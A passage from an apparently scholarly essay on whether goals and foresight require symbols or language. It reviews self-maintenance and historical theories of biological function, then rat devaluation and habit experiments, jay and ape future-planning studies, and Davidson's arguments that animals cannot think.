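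In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this account. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a starving cell that is still intact satisfies the definition as fully as a well-fed one. The definition alone therefore cannot explain why starvation is bad for the cell before it dies. Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of its survival from changes that take it further away, and to counteract the harmful ones before it reaches those limits. If a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is at 30 and losing 5 a minute, the cell has four minutes left. An adaptive cell responds to the fall during that time, whereas a merely robust one carries on unchanged until it recovers or dies.

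Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, start from constraints, which channel a process without being used up while the process lasts. An enzyme constrains a reaction, and a sloping board constrains a rolling ball. Unlike the ball, which does nothing to produce the board, a cell produces its own enzymes. A system has organisational closure when its constraints, in the words of Montévil and Mossio (2015), "both depend on and contribute to maintaining each other". The goal of such a system is its own conditions of existence, whereas a knife's goal is to cut things for somebody else.

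Self-maintenance requires more than a circle of causes. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and lakes feed clouds, so each part of the water cycle helps to bring about the others. But the water runs downhill because of slopes that the cycle did not make. Mossio and Bich concede that the river carves its bed, but argue that the cycle would exist even if the river did not do so. They conclude that the water cycle has no goal. By the same standard, a torpedo has no goals of its own, and neither does a language model running on computers that people build and power.

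The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who called organisms natural purposes because their parts produce one another and the whole. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* presents closure as a way to combine this idea with mechanism in a single causal account, which Kant could not do. The theory also owes something to Bertalanffy's open systems, which the psychologist Jean Piaget meant to complement when he introduced organisational closure in 1967. Energy and matter flow through the organism, while the relations of dependence among its parts form a closed loop.

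Closure answers Taylor's complaint about the torpedo, because the observer no longer has to supply the goal. But it supplies only one goal, continued existence, and only a conditional norm. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) write that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways, since otherwise it would cease to exist. It does not follow that the system ought to go on existing. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, doubts that any account of this kind can provide norms for purposes. He also objects that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction, fits the definition of autopoiesis without having any purpose. Mossio and Bich would reply that nobody has clearly shown a closed chemical network outside living things except in theoretical and computer models, and that a real one would be a borderline case of life.

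The bacterium poses a more awkward problem. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use, and that mutants unable to consume the sugar galactose still gather where there is more of it. The receptors detect galactose, not nourishment. So the mechanism that directs the swimming is not tracking what these theories name as its goal. (*E. coli* also has sensors that respond to changes in its own energy supply, and these fit Di Paolo's definition much better.)

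### Goals fixed by history

A mutant that swims towards galactose it cannot digest seems to be making a mistake, and one way to explain this is to look at its ancestors. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems so that biologists could talk of ends without implying that the future causes the present. His colleagues had been avoiding that implication by saying that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Ernst Mayr, another evolutionary biologist, restricted the word to systems that run on "a program of coded information". For him, a wood thrush migrates in order to escape the northern winter because it has an evolved program for doing so, while a stone falls only because of a natural law. As worded, his definition would also cover a machine with a stored program.

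The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave history a stricter role. On theories like hers, a trait's function is to do whatever made natural selection favour earlier instances of it. The heart is for pumping blood because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, and the thumping noise did not. The bacterium's swimming machinery is for reaching food, and it still has that function in the mutant, which cannot feed on what it reaches. This history can specify a more definite target than survival in general.

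According to Mossio and colleagues, the drawback of the historical theory is that a trait's function has no bearing on what the trait does for its owner now. Under that theory, an organ that has lost its use still has the function for which selection favoured it, whereas under the organisational theory it no longer does. A trait that has just begun to help its bearer, and that selection has not yet had time to favour, has a function under the organisational theory but not under the historical one.

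### A mule, a flame, a bee and a duplicate

Mules are nearly always sterile. If an organism's ultimate goal were to reproduce, as some versions of teleonomy suggest, nearly every mule would be born unable to achieve it. This is not a problem for Jonas, since a mule has to eat like any other animal. Nor is it a problem for Millikan, because the mule inherits its heart and legs from long lines of horses and donkeys that those organs helped to breed. The mule counts only against theories that base an organism's goals on its own prospects of having offspring.

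A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and creates an air current that draws in oxygen and carries off the waste gases. It has to keep going to exist, which is what Jonas says of organisms. Mossio and colleagues accept that the flame maintains itself and that its burning is teleological in a minimal way, but they deny that its parts have functions, because the parts all contribute to a single overall pattern. Five years later Mossio and Bich reserve "closure" for more complex systems and leave open whether flames constrain themselves at all. Critics have replied that a more detailed description of the flame reveals several constraints that sustain one another, so the verdict depends on how finely one describes it. Justin Garson adds the example of a gas leak in a laboratory, which persists because it knocks out anyone who comes to seal it. Di Paolo's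 theory does best here. It excludes the flame because a flame that is running out of wax just burns lower, with no means of registering the shortage and acting on it. Historical theories also exclude the flame, since it has no ancestors that natural selection favoured.

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her body, killing her. This is an error if her goal is her own survival, but not on the historical view, because colonies whose workers stung intruders left more descendants through their queens. Mossio and colleagues answer a similar objection about reproductive organs by proposing that individual organisms are parts of larger self-maintaining systems, though they admit that the theory of such systems is still missing. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) later argued more fully, in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*,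 that functions spanning generations fit the account. A bee colony could plausibly be one of these larger systems. But if the sting serves the colony, the bee is pursuing the colony's goal, much as a white blood cell pursues the body's. That gives up the claim that made Jonas's view attractive, that an organism's goals are its own.

In the last case, which is imaginary, molecules happen to fall together into an exact copy of a living *E. coli*. The copy swims up sugar gradients and divides, but it has no ancestors, so on the historical theory its swimming isn't for anything. Millikan accepts results like this because she was proposing a theory of what functions are in real organisms, and did not mean it to match every intuition about impossible ones. Self-maintenance accounts can give the copy goals once it has begun to repair and replace its parts. A duplicate of the thirsty rat matters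 more for the question of foresight. It would run to the same arm of the maze as the original, driven by the same processes in its brain. If the original has water in mind, it seems odd to deny that the duplicate does, though some defenders of the historical view do deny it.

### Pattee's symbols in the cell

Mayr's "coded information" involves symbols at a level far below speech. The American theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued for decades that life depends on such symbols. He built on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could make a copy of itself. Von Neumann's machine carries a description of itself. It follows the description as instructions for building the copy, then duplicates the description without interpreting it, so that the copy has one too. Cells do much the same with DNA. Pattee stressed that the genes also produce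 the machinery that reads them.

He called genes symbols because the laws of physics do not determine how a cell reads them. A cell translates genes into proteins three letters at a time, using molecules that match triplets to amino acids. Different molecules can match the same triplet differently. In the standard code, the triplet UGA marks the end of a protein. In human mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan. Both readings obey the laws of chemistry, and which one applies depends on the molecules doing the translation, much as the meaning of "chat" depends on whether it is read as English or French.

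Genetic symbols are somewhat arbitrary, like words, but they are not public symbols, because bacteria do not learn the code or use genes to think about absent proteins. Of the three senses of "symbol", they come closest to internal symbols, since the cell combines a small set of reusable triplets by rule. But the triplets specify the order of amino acids. The gene for a galactose receptor specifies how to build the receptor, and nothing in it stands for the galactose a millimetre away or for the state of having reached it, whereas Bertalanffy's argument was about goals that are present in thought.

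If Pattee is right, and only living things have goals of their own, then every such goal depends on symbols. This conclusion resembles the strongest version of the thesis, but it would be a claim about how living bodies build and copy themselves. The bacterium, the rat and the woman with the watering can would all meet the requirement equally, so it could not explain what sets her apart. Nor would it support the premise that an absent state can be in thought only through symbols. The claim about living bodies is also open to dispute. Maturana and Varela thought it arbitrary to single out the genome from all the processes that hold an organism together, and on the organisational account DNA is one constraint among many.

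### Levin's scale of goals

The American biologist Michael Levin regards goals as a matter of degree and attributes them to cells, tissues, animals and machines alike, so he uses neither life nor symbols as the dividing line. He measures an agent's size by the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue, and calls this extent its cognitive light cone. A bacterium's light cone covers a few micrometres and a few minutes, while a person's may reach beyond her own death, a point Cassirer also made about ideals.

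Levin's best evidence comes from flatworms that regrow missing parts. When experimenters cut out the middle of a worm and briefly treat that piece with a drug that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells, some pieces grow a head at each end. When they cut these two-headed worms again weeks later in plain water, the pieces again grow two heads, although no one has altered their genes. Levin infers that the tissue stores a target shape, partly as a pattern of voltages across cells, and that the drug changed this stored shape. In other experiments, tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places developed into largely normal frogs, as the misplaced parts moved along paths they do not normally take.

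Critics think the flatworm results can be explained without goals. Embryologists have long known that development can reach its usual result despite disturbances, and Conrad Waddington, who studied this closely, called such processes only "quasi-finalistic". The two-headed worm may just have two stable states, with the drug switching it from one to the other. Mossio and Bich object to cybernetics because it defines a goal the same way whether a designer or the organism's survival sets the target, and this objection applies to Levin too. Levin would not mind, since he wants a single scale for both. The flatworm results are a good reason to look for stored set points in tissue, which experimenters who thought only about genes might not have done, but they do not show that the tissue intends anything.

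Levin suggests a practical way to place a system on the scale by asking what it takes to change its behaviour. A mechanical clock needs new parts, a thermostat needs a new setting, a dog will respond to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Of these, only arguments require language. Rewards are harder to interpret, because a biscuit may strengthen the habit of sitting, or it may teach the dog that sitting brings a biscuit. The dog acts on a result that has not happened yet only in the second case, and we can't tell the two cases apart just by watching it sit when told.

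## Expected outcomes and foresight: experiments with animals

One way to test what the dog has learned is to make it dislike biscuits. If earlier biscuits simply strengthened a habit of sitting, the dog should sit as promptly as before, at least until someone gives it another biscuit. If it sits because it expects a biscuit, it should begin to hesitate immediately. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation and have mostly done it with rats.

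### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the rest averse to the free food. (Experimenters often do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill.) When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

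It matters that the lever delivered nothing. If it had delivered the spoiled food, the nasty results could have made the rats stop, since such results would eventually weaken even a pure habit. But no rat had ever got anything repellent by pressing the lever. The rats had learned at different times that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and they had to combine the two to press less.

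The rats pressed less when the value of the effect changed, although the conditions for pressing stayed the same. This counts against Langer's claim that an animal seeks only the conditions that let its act continue, not the act's effect. Something in the rats must also have stood for a food that was not in the box. Because it was wrong about what pressing would now bring, it counts as a representation.

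In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a single pole that they could push one way for one food and the opposite way for another. After the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that used to earn it. Since the pole was the same in both cases, the rats must have connected each movement with its own result. This answers a sceptic who says that the rats in the lever experiment avoided the lever because it reminded them of the food, with no idea of what pressing it would do.

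If "symbols" means public symbols, this is enough to refute the premise that only symbols can make an absent state present in thought. Someone defending Bertalanffy might answer that a rat's expectation is not a thought, but that would make the premise true by definition. A better reply is that expecting a pellet in the next second or two is hardly foresight. Experiments can help show how far ahead animals look.

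### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a criterion they had proposed five years earlier. An animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that the animal believes the action causes some outcome, that it desires that outcome, and that the action results from a rational combination of the two. Many psychologists call action based on such a belief and desire "goal-directed". This sense is much narrower than the one that applies to a torpedo, so "intentional" is less likely to cause confusion here.

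Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, an experimenter changes what the action does. Suppose that in any second when a rat presses, it has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet, and in any second when it does not press, it has none. The contribution of pressing is the difference between the two chances:

ΔP = P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter now starts to give free pellets too, with a 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press. A press brings food as often as before, so a mechanism that strengthened whatever the rat did just before eating would keep strengthening pressing. But ΔP is now zero, so pressing is wasted effort. Rats do press less after this treatment, which is usually called contingency degradation and is described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. They might also press less because the free pellets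 distract them or fill them up. Experimenters can deal with this by training two actions and making only one of them pointless. For example, the rats in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* learned two responses and went through both a devaluation test and a selective degradation test.

Under an omission schedule, responding cancels food that would otherwise have come, so ΔP is negative. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signals food and pecked at the light whenever it came on. They then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. After a while the pigeon stopped pecking, but then the food came back and it began to peck again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often go on indefinitely.

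Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought this behaviour could still rest on a belief. Wayne Hershberger had rigged a food bowl to retreat when chicks ran towards it and approach when they backed away. The chicks kept running at it, but they still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that running works. The pigeon's cycles of pecking count against this explanation. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but the free food revived the pecking. The light attracts the bird because it is paired with food, regardless of what the bird does.

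This casts doubt on whether the thirsty rat in the maze is pursuing a goal, because running to a place where it once drank is also a kind of approach. Rats, too, keep approaching a food site when doing so prevents the food from appearing, though they press a lever less once pressing stops producing food. By this criterion, the evidence for goal pursuit is stronger for a rat pressing a lever than for a rat running a maze, although the maze seems the more natural example.

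### Why a rat may need a second taste

When experimenters put rats off sugar by making them ill, the rats immediately go less often to the place where sugar arrives, but they keep pressing the lever for it. They press less only after they have tasted the sugar again. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, remarks that the rats have to be reminded that they no longer like sugar, and concludes from the contrast between pressing and approach that flexibility is not all or nothing.

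Balleine and Dickinson had found this in 1991 with thirsty rats that earned sugar solution in a single session and got a lithium injection either immediately or after a delay. Robert Rescorla then found that rats did not need the second taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, traced the disagreement to a detail of the apparatus. In the earlier experiments, the rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, so pressing was one step further from the sugar than it was in Rescorla's experiments.

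They tested this idea on sixteen thirsty rats. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever to get sugar solution, and half had to do the two in the opposite order. Straight after the only session with sugar, some of the rats had an injection that made them ill. The others had it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off sugar. The next day, when neither action produced anything, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but both groups performed the first action equally often. In a further experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them then drank sugar solution again. Drinking it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

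So the final action behaves like approach and responds at once to a change in what the rat would enjoy. The earlier action depends on a stored estimate of how good the sugar is, which the rat can update only by tasting it. The same holds for hunger and thirst. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats that learned to earn sugar solution while hungry did not adjust their pressing when they became thirsty, unless they had already drunk the solution while thirsty.

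The rats seem to desire something they remember as good, but to have no way of working out how they would like it in a state in which they have never tried it. Heyes and Dickinson point out that a hasty experimenter would have concluded that the rats had no desires at all. People can work out whether they would like something from what they are told, so someone who hears that the oysters are off can cancel the order without eating one first.

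### From action to habit

Enough training can remove the effect of devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they no longer liked the pellets, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing anyway. Both groups look equally purposeful, but only the less practised rats press because of what they expect. The woman with the watering can could also come to act out of habit. After years of filling it every Thursday, she might find herself filling it one evening even though the neighbour had moved out.

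Habit formation depends on the reward schedule as well as the number of repetitions. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a pellet for, say, every tenth press, so going from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its pellets from two to four. On an interval schedule, a press earns a pellet only if about 30 seconds have passed since the last pellet. The rat then gets roughly two pellets a minute at either speed, so pressing faster makes little difference that it could notice. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that interval schedules produce habits faster. Rats that work for two different rewards with two different actions do not seem to form habits at all. In one experiment in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats had constant access to a lever that gave sugar for every five presses,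 and they still adjusted to devaluation after 43 sessions.

Rats press a lever out of habit when their dorsomedial striatum stops working. If the dorsolateral striatum stops working instead, rats with an established habit go back to pressing for the outcome. Mice can press the same lever for the same pellet out of habit in one setting and for the outcome in another. These findings are good evidence that two processes control behaviour. But Watson and colleagues warn that failing the devaluation test is weak evidence of habit, because a confused or exploring rat would fail it too, and an experiment may be too small to detect a change.

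Researchers have had great trouble producing the same shift in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, while people with one day of practice pressed less. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) then ran five experiments, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, and more practice did not strengthen habits in any of them. Two of the five were attempts to repeat the 2009 result. In another, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes, and the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the shock that could no longer come.

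Two later attempts to repeat the 2009 study also found no effect of practice, although many participants in both groups seemed not to care that they were full. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by telling participants that it now meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. More practice did not weaken the adjustment and may have strengthened it, since 40 of the 52 students with three days of training clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. Those who adjusted less also rated the losing outcome higher, which suggests that some of them were still pursuing it.

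Degradation tests have produced the same result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which a key press that had raised the chance of reward began to lower it. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice. Habits do appear when people have little time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), heavily practised participants were biased towards their old responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but hardly at all when they took two or three seconds. The most likely explanation is that people form habits but can usually override them.

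Acting because of an expected outcome doesn't require language, since rats can do it, and creatures that have language can still act without thinking of the outcome. Devaluation tests show whether a particular action is goal-directed or habitual, and the same lever press can change from one to the other.

### Mazes, maps and places the rat is not in

The American psychologist Edward Tolman had argued long before that rats learn facts about their surroundings and use them later. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze with fourteen choice points. Some always found food at the end and steadily made fewer errors. Others never found any and improved much less. A third group found no food until the eleventh day, and by the next day they did about as well as the rats that had always found it. They had evidently been learning the layout while it was of no use to them, which Tolman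 called latent learning.

An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt is closer to the case of the thirsty rat. They let rats explore a Y-shaped maze, with water in one arm and food in the other, when the rats wanted neither. When the experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the rats tended to choose the arm that held what they needed. But rats that were thirsty while exploring did much worse when they were later hungry, as though they had paid attention only to the water.

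Latent learning shows that an animal can store knowledge before it has the goal that the knowledge serves, but not that the rat meets the Heyes and Dickinson criterion. Once a rat has eaten in the last box, that box may attract it as the light attracted the pigeon, and the attraction could spread back along the route through links between one place and the next. Heyes and Dickinson likewise argue that a cognitive map might guide an animal's movements without working as a belief. They think the way to find out is to test whether the animal uses the map rationally when its actions have unusual results.

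Researchers can also study foresight by recording from the brain. Many cells in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one spot, so researchers can tell roughly where the rat is from which cells are active. In a study published in 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded these cells while rats searched for food in a square arena with 36 wells. One "home" well kept refilling, and its position changed from day to day. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it was to the home well, sometimes a path it had not just taken.

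Later work has made it less certain that the rat was picturing its route. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that such sequences in their maze mostly represented places where the rats had found food before or had not been for some time, and did not predict where a rat would go next. That looks more like maintaining memories than planning. While a rat is moving, its cells also produce quick sweeps of activity that represent places ahead of it. Vollan and colleagues (2025) found that these sweeps point alternately left and right, and extend even to places the rat has never visited and cannot reach. The sweeps fitted a rule for covering as much of the surrounding space as possible, and that rule does not include a goal.

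In the clearest case, Chongxi Lai and colleagues (2023) rewarded rats for controlling their own brain activity. They put the rats in a virtual arena while a computer decoded locations from their hippocampal activity in real time. In one task, the decoded location set the rat's own position in the arena, and in another it set the position of an object. The rats learned to move the object to a goal and keep it there for several seconds by activating the pattern for that place while they were elsewhere. This is direct evidence that a rat can, in a sense, bring an absent place to mind when doing so earns a reward. Whether rats routinely choose between routes this way is much less clear.

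Wild chimpanzees also seem to think ahead about where they are going. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) discusses a study that followed five females for 275 days. The chimpanzees set out earlier in the morning for fruit that competitors were likely to finish. But they might have been hungry when they left, and many psychologists would not count a plan to satisfy present hunger as real foresight.

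### Needs the animal does not feel yet

Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate a future event and act on it when the event involves a need they do not currently have. A person, by contrast, may fill a water bottle before a long walk without being thirsty. The psychologist Endel Tulving suggested a test based on an Estonian story, retold in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. To pass the test, an animal must obtain something in one place that it will need later in another, with nothing around it at the time to prompt the act.

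To pass the Bischof-Köhler test, an animal must act for a need it does not yet have. Bertalanffy's true purposes require only foresight of a goal. A thirsty man who sets out for a distant well has that foresight, even though he is acting on a present need. An animal could therefore fail the test and still have true purposes.

Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007), including Dickinson, tested western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. For six days, each bird spent its mornings alternately in a room where it got breakfast and a room where it did not. The food was powdered, so the birds could not hide it. On the sixth evening, they unexpectedly got whole nuts. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were not hungry. In another experiment, the birds got a different food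 in each room, and they hid in each room the food they did not get there.

The jays had only one chance to hide food, so they cannot have been repeating something they remembered doing to make an earlier store that proved useful. Sara Shettleworth suggests another explanation that does without foresight, which is that jays tend to even out their supplies by putting each food where they have found less of it. This would protect the supplies against thieves, and the birds would not need to anticipate breakfast to do it.

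Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, tested whether jays hide food by anticipating what each place will offer or by evening out the foods available there. For nine days they took jays to rooms A, B and C in turn and alternated two foods, so that a bird might have peanuts in A, macadamias in B, peanuts in C, then macadamias in A. By the end, room A would have offered peanuts twice and macadamias once. A bird evening out supplies should hide macadamias there, while a bird that had worked out the pattern would expect macadamias on its next visit to A and should hide peanuts. In two experiments, with nine birds and then eight, the jays did neither, and spread their stores evenly over the rooms.

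The result does little to weaken the findings from Raby's birds, because those birds belonged to a different species and the new task required a jay to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one, which many people would miss. The result does not support Shettleworth's explanation either.

Raby's experiment is not the strictest test, because the jays might simply have associated one room with going hungry more than the other. Other researchers fed jays one food until they were tired of it, then let them store food for a time when they would want it again. The jays preferred to hide the food they would want later, even though they had little appetite for it when they hid it. But these birds had several rounds, so they could have repeated what had worked in the first. Amodio and colleagues conclude that neither learning explanation alone covers all the published experiments on food hiding,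 but that the two together do. Results from other species are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test, and that on tests of future need squirrel monkeys succeeded while rats and rhesus macaques seem to have failed.

Apes and ravens have done well in tests with tools, which don't involve any inherited routine for hiding food. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of a device. They then blocked the device, let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six useless ones, and sent it to another room while a keeper cleared away whatever it left behind. An hour later, the ape could return to the device, which was now working. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back, and two did so after fourteen hours overnight. To test whether the apes just liked to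 carry objects that had brought them grapes, the experimenters gave other apes a grape merely for coming back with the tool, with no device in the room. These apes brought it much less often. Thomas Suddendorf objected that the apes might have wanted a grape all along, so their need was not in the future. *Why might animals remember?* mentions a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans sometimes chose a tool for later over an immediate reward, which at least shows that they do not always act on a present desire.

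Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it, and to exchange a token for food. The ravens later chose the right stone or token from a tray of objects when no box or exchange partner was in sight, and used it after delays of up to seventeen hours. They also tended to choose it over a smaller piece of food they could eat at once.

Johan Lind (2018) showed in simulations that ordinary associative learning could produce much of this. The idea is that an object gains value each time it leads to food. Let the value v start at zero and move a fifth of the way to 1 after every success, so that

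v → v + 0.2(1 − v)

After ten successes, the stone's value, v, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A bird that always picks the option with the highest value will then choose the stone over objects that have never earned it anything and over a scrap of food worth 0.5. It will look both far-sighted and patient, even though nothing in the calculation refers to the future.

A better test makes the right choice depend on the coming task, by using devices that need different tools. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) showed New Caledonian crows a baited device, offered them a choice of objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device they had just seen over both a modest piece of food and tools that had been useful before. A single stored value for each object cannot explain this. But the crows may instead have learned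 "after this device, take that tool", which is hard to rule out whenever animals have been trained with both the devices and the tools.

The planning studies make the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis doubtful but do not quite refute it, because most of the best results come from a few birds or apes and can still be explained by learning. The case against the premise about public symbols rests instead on the rat experiments, which involve short delays but have much better controls.

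### What stands for the pellet

These experiments provide less evidence about internal symbols, the reusable elements that combine by rule. A rat can pass the devaluation test with two associations, one between pressing a lever and a food, and one between that food and feeling sick. Both must use the same representation of the food, or the rat could not connect them. That representation is therefore reusable in a modest way, but a chain of two associations falls far short of a rule for building structured contents.

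The belief half of the criterion seems to require more structure. "Pressing causes pellets" is different from "pellets cause pressing", but a bare association only brings one to mind when the other occurs. A rat that presses less when ΔP falls to zero is sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference. It might have a structured belief, or it might only keep a running estimate of how strongly pressing and pellets are correlated. Knowledge and desire can also be disrupted separately in a single response. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats that received a drug when the experimenters reactivated their memory of lever pressing. They still responded to a change in the food's value, but no longer properly to a change in what pressing did. This could be because belief and desire are separate elements, but a simpler attraction to food taking over would explain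 it equally well.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that combine with one another and with knowledge of the world, and they count devaluation among the tests for such goals. They imagine a rat that in one situation wants a big cheese and a small blue one off to one side of the way there, and in another wants the big cheese and a small pink one off to the other side. With all three cheeses available, a rat that averaged the two routes would walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas a rat that combined the goals before planning would collect all three. An experimenter could test this in real rats, but success need not mean that they had anything like a sentence inside them. A program that gives each cheese a number and searches for the route with the highest total would also collect all three. Abel and Ho would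 regard those numbers as a goal language with a very simple syntax, so whether the rat has internal symbols depends partly on how much structure a symbol must have.

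## Belief, intention and reasons: arguments that they depend on language

Some philosophers think a creature without language cannot have beliefs, intentions or reasons, or cannot act on them. Glock (2000) calls this view lingualism in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*. When a rat stops pressing a lever for a food it has come to dislike, we naturally say that it believed pressing would bring the food and that it no longer wants any. Lingualists think no experiment could justify this description. If they are right, the rat experiments do not refute Bertalanffy, because whatever stands for the food in a rat's head is not a thought about a goal.

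The best-known arguments that thought requires language come from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. By his own count, he gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think" before he wrote *Rational Animals* (1982). He admitted that the talks' title was tendentious, and said he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

### The dog at the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher, described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

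Davidson is doubtful. The oak happens to be the oldest tree nearby, and it may also be the one the cat climbed last time. A person might think of the tree in one of these ways and not the other, so it would make sense to ask which one figures in a person's belief. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the same question about a dog.

What someone intends also depends on how the object is described. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson points out that someone can intend to bite the apple in his hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even though they are the same apple. A man who takes an apple instead of a pear may like apples better, or he may want the fruit on his left, the red one, or the one he thinks cost more. Unlike with a dog, we can ask him which it was.

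The argument is that beliefs and intentions pick things out under some descriptions and not others, and that only speech can show which. Davidson concedes that this does not prove dogs have no thoughts. It shows at most that, without speech, the evidence would fit many different attributions of belief and intention equally well.

Even that is too strong, because experimenters can often find out which description fits an animal without verbal reports. A rat that always turns right to reach water may be heading for a particular place, or it may just be turning right. Psychologists can find out by starting it from the opposite side of the maze, where a right turn would take it away from the water. A similar test could show whether the dog favours trees where it has lost a cat before. No test is likely to show that it thinks of the oak as the oldest tree, since nothing it does depends on the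 age of trees. It is reasonable to conclude that the dog does not think of the oak in that way, but it could still have a belief about where the cat went.

Some ambiguity about what a dog believes will remain after any number of tests, but the same is true of people. Glock (2014) explains in *Reasons for Action* that Davidson thought human speech and behaviour could be interpreted in equally correct but incompatible ways. If this ambiguity does not show that people lack beliefs, it is not enough to show that dogs do.

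### Beliefs that come in networks

One could also say that the dog believes, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog would still have to think of the oak as a tree, which requires many other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these is essential, but Davidson sees no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree unless the dog has many beliefs of this kind. Similarly, someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable object.

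Plausibly, nobody can have just one belief, but that doesn't mean the others must be like ours. A dog probably expects trees to be solid, to stay where they are, to hold smells, and to be climbable by cats but not by dogs. Those expectations support a belief about a climbable thing over there, even if they don't amount to our idea of a tree.

Davidson thinks that, because beliefs, desires and intentions come only in large sets, the difference between having some and having none is "dramatic". One of his own examples suggests otherwise. He asks whether people in antiquity really believed that the earth was flat, since they knew nothing of the solar system and so may not have been thinking of *this* earth at all. He says that the more someone gets right about a thing, the sharper his mistakes about it are. If so, a belief can be more or less definitely about something, and the dog's belief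 about the oak may be rather indefinite. Glock similarly thinks that the arguments from descriptions and from networks, though illuminating, do not rule out simple thoughts in animals. We describe these thoughts in words whose connections go far beyond anything the animal can do, which is why the descriptions seem slightly wrong even when they are justified.

### Understanding that one could be mistaken

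Davidson put most weight on a different argument, which has two premises.

1. Only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs.
2. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have the concept of belief.

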